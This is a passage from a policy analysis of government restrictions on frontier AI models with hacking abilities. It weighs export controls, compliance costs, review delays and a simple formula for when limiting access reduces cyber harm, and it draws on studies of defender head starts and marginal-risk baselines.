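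Customers who switch to Chinese models may face restrictions from Beijing too. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that is already public, and open-source exports would need only a simplified licence. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

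A foreign company that has downloaded GLM-5.3 could therefore keep it, but could not count on getting its successor. Woodward and Rogoyski, who warned of this in August, advise organisations to keep their own copies of open models and the hardware to run them, because a download site can close as suddenly as an online service. If both governments restrict their best models, American developers will lose fewer customers to China, and third countries will have more reason to build their own models.

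### Protection from competitors

Rules that cost every developer the same amount can protect large companies. If testing and legal work for a release cost $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue, while one with $50 million would spend 40 per cent. Anthropic's proposed exemption for small developers would remove that burden.

A ban on a class of competitors would protect incumbents far more. MacCarthy suspects that banning Chinese models appeals partly because, like American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, it would keep out a cheaper product. The price of processing text with AI fell by 97 per cent between the end of 2024 and October 2026, according to figures from the research firm Morningstar cited by Yeni Şafak. Open models were only one cause, and nobody has estimated how much prices would rise if American companies could not use them.

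When reports of possible limits on Chinese open-weight models spread in July, companies mostly took positions that suited what they sell. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint statement in which Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others defended open models, partly by arguing that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. The leading closed developers did not sign the statement as first published, and OpenAI and Anthropic were making their own case about Chinese models in Washington that week. Nvidia profits when more organisations run their own models, while OpenAI and Anthropic profit when fewer do. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but either side could be right about the danger.

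The June order took Anthropic's best model off the market while competitors went on selling theirs, so it did nothing to protect the market leader. A restriction based on a model's hacking ability will usually affect the most advanced developer first. Incumbents have more to gain from rules with high fixed costs, or from a ban on open or foreign models that are less capable than their own.

### What predictable rules might save

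Some regulation could reduce these costs. Hogue-Spears argues that companies can plan around China's system because its requirements are public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before opening to the public. Baidu released its chatbot 16 days after the rules took effect, and Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed the filing by the end of 2025. China's industry has grown quickly under compulsory review, but it might have grown faster without it, so this is not evidence that review helped. The Chinese assessments have also mostly concerned content rather than hacking.

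Buyers may also trust a tested product more. A hospital that cannot judge a model for itself might adopt one sooner if a competent public body had tested it. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it for frontier models. Anthropic wants some regulation of this kind. It protested against the June order but supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

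A serious accident could harm the industry more than a delay would. The Hugging Face break-in did limited damage, yet the AI Kill Switch Act followed within days of OpenAI's admission. If a commercial model helped bring down a payment system, the pressure for restrictions would be far greater, and the resulting ban might last much longer than a 30-day review. No one has quantified that risk either.

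A 30-day wait takes up about 60 per cent of the median gap between a leading developer's releases in 2026, which is 49 days. Supporters of review also say that 30 days is short beside a normal release cycle, which was true in 2023 but no longer is. Models also earn most of their money while they are new. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

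Even so, a regular wait does less harm than these figures suggest. If a developer finishes a model every 49 days and holds each one for 30, customers still get a new model every 49 days. Each arrives a month late, but the delay does not grow with each release. The loss is greater if competitors do not have to wait. Open models trail closed ones by about four months in general ability, so a 30-day review that applied only to American developers would cut their lead by about a quarter.

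## When delay is worth its cost

A restriction keeps a capability from some attackers for a while, but it also slows the repairs that would protect people once the restriction ends. Premise 5, the claim that the time gained outweighs the restriction's drawbacks, depends on how these two effects compare. A simple formula with invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off, but it does not forecast outcomes.

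### A simple model of delay

Let h be the expected harm per month if every attacker had the capability and nobody had hardened anything. As defenders fix flaws and replace old software, exposure shrinks, and the monthly harm shrinks with it. If all defenders can use the AI model, exposure shrinks at a rate of r a month. When r is 0.10, roughly a tenth of the remaining exposure disappears each month, and the total harm over all future months is h/r, or 10h.

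Under a restriction, only vetted defenders have the AI model, so exposure shrinks at a slower rate, s. The restriction lasts L months, and then everyone gets access. Some attackers carry on regardless, because they have stolen access, a rival model or enough skill of their own. They account for a share q of the harm. The total is then:

h[e^(−sL)/r + q(1 − e^(−sL))/s]

Here e^(−sL) is the share of the exposure that remains when the restriction ends. The first term is the harm after that date, and the second is the harm before it from attackers the restriction does not stop.

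If s = 0.05, L = 6 and q = 0.2, 74 per cent of the exposure remains after six months of restriction. With open access, defenders work twice as fast and reach the same point in three months. The harm after that point is 7.4h in both cases. Before it, open access leads to about 2.6h of harm over three months with every attacker active, while the restriction leads to about 1.0h over six months at a fifth of the monthly harm. The totals are 10h with open access and about 8.4h with the restriction, so the restriction prevents about 1.6h of harm.

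If q is 0.6, the six months cost 3.1h and the total rises to about 10.5h. The restriction now does more harm than good.

### How much leakage a restriction can tolerate

In general, a restriction reduces harm only if q is less than s/r. If vetted defenders work at half speed, the same repairs take twice as long, so the restriction has to cut monthly harm by more than half to reduce the total. If they work at 80 per cent of full speed, the restriction helps as long as unstopped attackers account for less than 80 per cent of the harm, and at 20 per cent of full speed that limit falls to 20 per cent.

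If a ban also stops defenders, s is zero. With q = 0.2, the attackers it fails to stop do 1.2h of harm in six months. When everyone then gets the AI model, every flaw is still in place, so the full 10h of harm follows, for a total of 11.2h. Even a ban with no leakage would only postpone the 10h.

This condition does not depend on the size of h, so two people who disagree a thousandfold about how dangerous a model is could still agree on whether restricting it would reduce the harm from attacks. This helps because h is very hard to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked security experts how much AI would add to the harm from one kind of attack, the experts' answers diverged more as the test tasks got harder. Their estimates of h would therefore be least reliable for the most capable models.

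Nobody has measured q either. Because q is a share of harm, not of attackers, a few state-backed groups could count for more than thousands of amateurs. Lawfare interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the main English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer restrict AI's hacking capabilities to well-meaning users. If that interpretation is right, q is already high.

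The ratio s/r is high for widely shared software, which a few vetted organisations can repair for everyone, and low for a hospital's own badly configured network.

Slow repairs limit what any restriction can achieve. In the autumn of 2026, open-source maintainers were fixing only about 2 per cent a month of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If s is 0.02 and open access would raise it only to 0.025, a six-month restriction easily passes the test at q = 0.2, but it saves only 3.4h out of a total of 40h. Doubling the speed of repair would save 20h without restricting access.

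### Shorter delays and other costs

A restriction also has costs unrelated to security, such as lost use of the model, more expensive investment and customers who move abroad. In the main example, the restriction saves 1.6h over six months, so it is worthwhile only if these other costs stay below about 0.26h a month. That limit would be $260 million a month if h were $1 billion and $26 million if h were $100 million, so people who disagree about the danger may also disagree about whether the restriction is worthwhile.

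The saving shrinks if open models catch up sooner and the restriction has to end earlier:

| Length of restriction | Harm avoided | Limit on other costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 2.4h | 0.24h a month |
| 8 months | 2.0h | 0.25h a month |
| 6 months | 1.6h | 0.26h a month |
| 4 months | 1.1h | 0.27h a month |

Cutting the restriction from ten months to four removes more than half the benefit. The monthly limit rises slightly, because a restriction does the most good at the start, when exposure is highest. Short restrictions can therefore be worthwhile if the other costs also accrue monthly. One-off costs, such as setting up a vetting system, are harder to recover over a short restriction. A one-off cost of 1h would use up nearly all the benefit of a four-month restriction but less than half that of a ten-month one.

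A restriction can also last too long. Suppose an equally good open-weight model appears after six months, but officials keep the closed one restricted for another two. During those two months, every attacker has the capability while most defenders still work at the slower rate. The extra two months undo 0.7h, nearly half of what the restriction had saved. Officials should therefore watch for such a release and be ready to lift the restriction at once.

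### Two more detailed models

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of a model as a game in which a developer decides how long a defender has the model before an attacker gets it. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch.

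Giving both sides a better model at the same time mostly helps the attacker, because the defender has more steps to complete. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and the defender was hardly better off. Giving the defender Mythos Preview first reduced attack frequency by about a fifth. The best head start was 24 weeks, which worked better than either releasing the model immediately or withholding it from everyone.

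The 24-week figure depends heavily on the study's assumptions. It comes from a game with two software flaws, and when the game had only one, the best head start was 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also had no public data on what delay costs a developer, and they estimated the models' abilities using five AI-simulated experts. They are more confident that some head start helps, as it did in 80 to 95 per cent of their simulations for each new model.

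But their game has only one defender, who gets the model at once. In the formula, this makes s equal to r, so a restriction helps if it prevents any of the harm. The assumption removes the main objection to restriction, that it shuts out most defenders.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how quickly skilled attackers and ordinary defenders find substitutes for an AI model that its developer withholds. If attackers find them faster, as they might by stealing a model or buying access through middlemen, the restriction gives them an advantage over the defenders it shuts out. The restriction can still be worthwhile because it also keeps the capability from less skilled attackers, who would misuse the model only if it were easy to get.

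Commey also calculates the chance that a head start succeeds, meaning that the chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. Even an unlimited head start would barely improve those odds, because attackers would still usually find a substitute first. If defenders need about five months and attackers about five and a half, which is close to the measured lag of open models, a six-month head start succeeds 48 per cent of the time by the same formula.

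Commey compared policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions and found that none was best in every case. Releasing open weights with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of combinations, giving defenders a head start in 31 per cent, keeping the model closed in 18 per cent and releasing weights with minimal safeguards in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities. When Commey narrowed or widened the range of assumptions, the share for keeping the model closed varied between 8 and 32 per cent.

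### What the simple formula leaves out

**Rare extreme losses.** The formula adds up average harm, so it gives one $100 billion disaster the same weight as a thousand separate $100 million losses, although the disaster is far more likely to be systemic. Giving disasters more weight favours restriction if restriction stops the attackers who might cause one, but counts against it if those attackers already have the capability, because restriction then slows hardening and leaves more systems that they can bring down at once.

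Programmers keep writing flawed software, so exposure never falls to zero. The break-even condition stays the same, because the same trade-off applies to old flaws and to those that appear during a restriction. If new flaws add 5 per cent of the original exposure each month, the six-month restriction reduces harm by about 1.8h instead of 1.6h. But each month's new flaws eventually cause another 0.5h of harm even with open access, and this continues long after the restriction ends. New flaws therefore slightly strengthen the case for a given restriction, but they strengthen the case for safer software much more.

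**Successive models.** A better AI model can find flaws that the last one missed, which raises exposure again. This is a reason to repeat the restriction, since vetted defenders could use another head start. But repeating it also puts ordinary defenders at a greater disadvantage. At the 2026 pace of a new frontier model about every 49 days, a six-month restriction on each would keep them three or four models behind. They would also never get a head start on attackers, because each model would reach both groups on the same day.

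Because nobody can recall open weights after release, but a government can later lift a restriction, there is a case for waiting, provided that officials use the time to learn something. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, and a month of investigation would reveal which. A fixed six-month restriction saves about 0.5h on average. Lifting it after one month if q turns out to be 0.6 raises the average saving to about 0.7h. The case for waiting is weaker for closed models, because a developer can withdraw them after release.

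### Marginal risk as a test

The harm h should include only the restricted model's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into six steps. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model, looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states what remains uncertain. The paper applies these steps to seven studies of misuse and finds six of them incomplete.

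Kapoor and colleagues judged at the time that open models' ability to find software flaws added little risk, partly because they assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools. Models have since become far better at hacking, and a restriction can make that assumption false if most defenders are waiting for approval to use the model. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their test is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out what people lose if the developer withholds it.

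The test is useful for judging a particular scare. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks gives a score of zero when a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with a similar harness and without extra expert help.

It is hard to choose what to compare a new model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. With the second baseline, every new model can look safe while the total danger keeps growing. If each of ten successive models adds 5 per cent to the expected harm, the total rises by 63 per cent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against comparing a new model with everything on the market, because some models already available have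 poor safeguards.

Developers have a reason to prefer the lenient baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies referred to competitors' models in their safety policies, openly or by implication. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can judge a rival's safeguards from outside. They add that an airline could not persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

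OpenAI used a similar comparison when it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in 2025, concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this standard a moving target that nobody outside the company oversees. The problem would get worse if developers also counted models they expected their rivals to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might then behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

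The two baselines suit different decisions. A government deciding whether to restrict one model should compare it with what attackers can already get, because the restriction can only remove what the model adds to that. To decide how much to spend on defence, the government should compare the present danger with the danger before AI, because defence has to handle the total.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the comparison with existing models to open weights. It would reserve the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for models that exceed the closed frontier, and require only simplified checks for those well below it. This fits the formula, since a weak open model adds little to h. But several developers could each release a model just below the frontier, so somebody would still have to track how much those models add to h in total.

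### The precautionary argument

Under the precautionary argument, when an action might cause severe and irreversible harm, people should guard against that harm without waiting for proof. The argument applies most naturally to heavy-tailed losses, where a few extreme events account for most of the total.

If cyber attacks cost $1 billion in most years but have a 2 per cent chance each year of costing $500 billion, the average is about $11 billion a year, and the rare disaster accounts for about 90 per cent of it. There is about a 90 per cent chance of five years passing without a disaster, and anyone who judged by those years would put the annual cost at $1 billion and make h far too small. They would have the data to correct the estimate only after a disaster had happened.

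The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works badly for this kind of decision. Some industries set a ceiling on risk instead. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A government could set a similar ceiling for AI models, but nobody can yet estimate the chance that a given model will cause a systemic failure.

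The main objection is that precaution should also cover the risk of weakening defence. If a restriction delays the repair of a flaw that a thousand banks share, and an attacker it didn't stop finds that flaw, the restriction has contributed to the disaster it was meant to prevent. Closed access also has rare dangers. Commey lists a break-in at the developer, political capture and a failure that affects every customer at once. As Commey raised the assumed harm from such events, the share of cases in which keeping the model closed was the best policy fell from 26 to 13 per cent.

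Precaution alone therefore cannot decide whether to restrict, because both choices risk disaster, but it is more useful for deciding how to restrict. Ziosi and colleagues mention a method from climate planning that tests each option against many possible futures and looks for one that does tolerably well in most of them. Tested this way with the formula, the six-month restriction saves 2.6h if it stops every attacker and loses 2.6h if it stops none. If vetted defenders work at 80 per cent of full speed instead of half, the best case improves to a saving of 3.8h and the worst case to a loss of 1.0h. A government that knows nothing about q can therefore still improve the outcome by helping defenders work faster.

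### Where the main positions disagree

In the spring of 2026, Rostoum wrote for CEPA that the White House wanted control, OpenAI wanted speed, and Anthropic wanted caution. This description helps show where these positions conflict.

Advocates of broad access for defenders think that s/r is low and q is high. In an interview with Help Net Security, Jaya Baloo advises security chiefs to plan as though their adversaries already have capable models, and says she thinks restriction hurts security teams much more than it hinders attackers. If vetted defenders work at only a fifth of full speed and half of the harm comes from attackers whom the restriction misses, a six-month restriction adds 1.7h of harm. Baloo suggests copying the process American officials use to weigh the benefits to society of disclosing a software flaw against those of keeping it secret. Officials could make the same comparison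 for each model, but they would need estimates of s/r and q.

The April dispute over extending access to Anthropic's Mythos model was about how far to loosen a restriction. Each new approved organisation can speed up repairs, but it can also leak. Suppose the extra organisations raise s from 0.05 to 0.06 in the main example. Admitting them reduces total harm as long as q stays below about 0.29, up from 0.2. Neither side published figures that would show whether the real expansion met such a test.

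Supporters of staged release believe a small group can do most of the useful repairs. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes small, trusted coalitions that would use AI to speed up testing and patching, perhaps with models stripped of dangerous abilities in other fields. If such a group worked at 80 per cent of full speed, a four-month restriction at q = 0.2 would save about 2.1h, more than a six-month restriction would save at half speed. Commey would tie the end of a head start to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, so that a company could not keep privileged access without protecting anything. Özcan and colleagues would similarly make each further step in releasing open weights depend on demonstrated safety.

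Supporters of licensing think that h differs greatly between models and that officials can tell which ones are dangerous. Suppose the other costs of restriction are 0.5h a month, or 3h over six months. Restricting an ordinary model would then be a mistake, because it would save only 1.6h. For a model ten times as harmful, the saving would be about 16h, while the other costs would still be 3h. Licensing could therefore be worthwhile even if restricting most models is not, but only if the tests pick out the right ones. Opponents doubt that officials can do this, or expect reviews to take so long that the other costs exceed the savings.

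Halting development, unlike withdrawing a model, lets defenders keep the tools they already have. People who want a halt usually fear more than hacking, so the formula covers only part of their case. If defenders can work at half speed with existing tools and every developer in the world stops, a two-year halt would prevent about 7h of the 10h of harm that the next model would otherwise cause. If developers elsewhere carry on and q rises to 0.6, the same halt adds 1.4h of harm. The security case for a halt therefore depends mainly on whether other countries join it.
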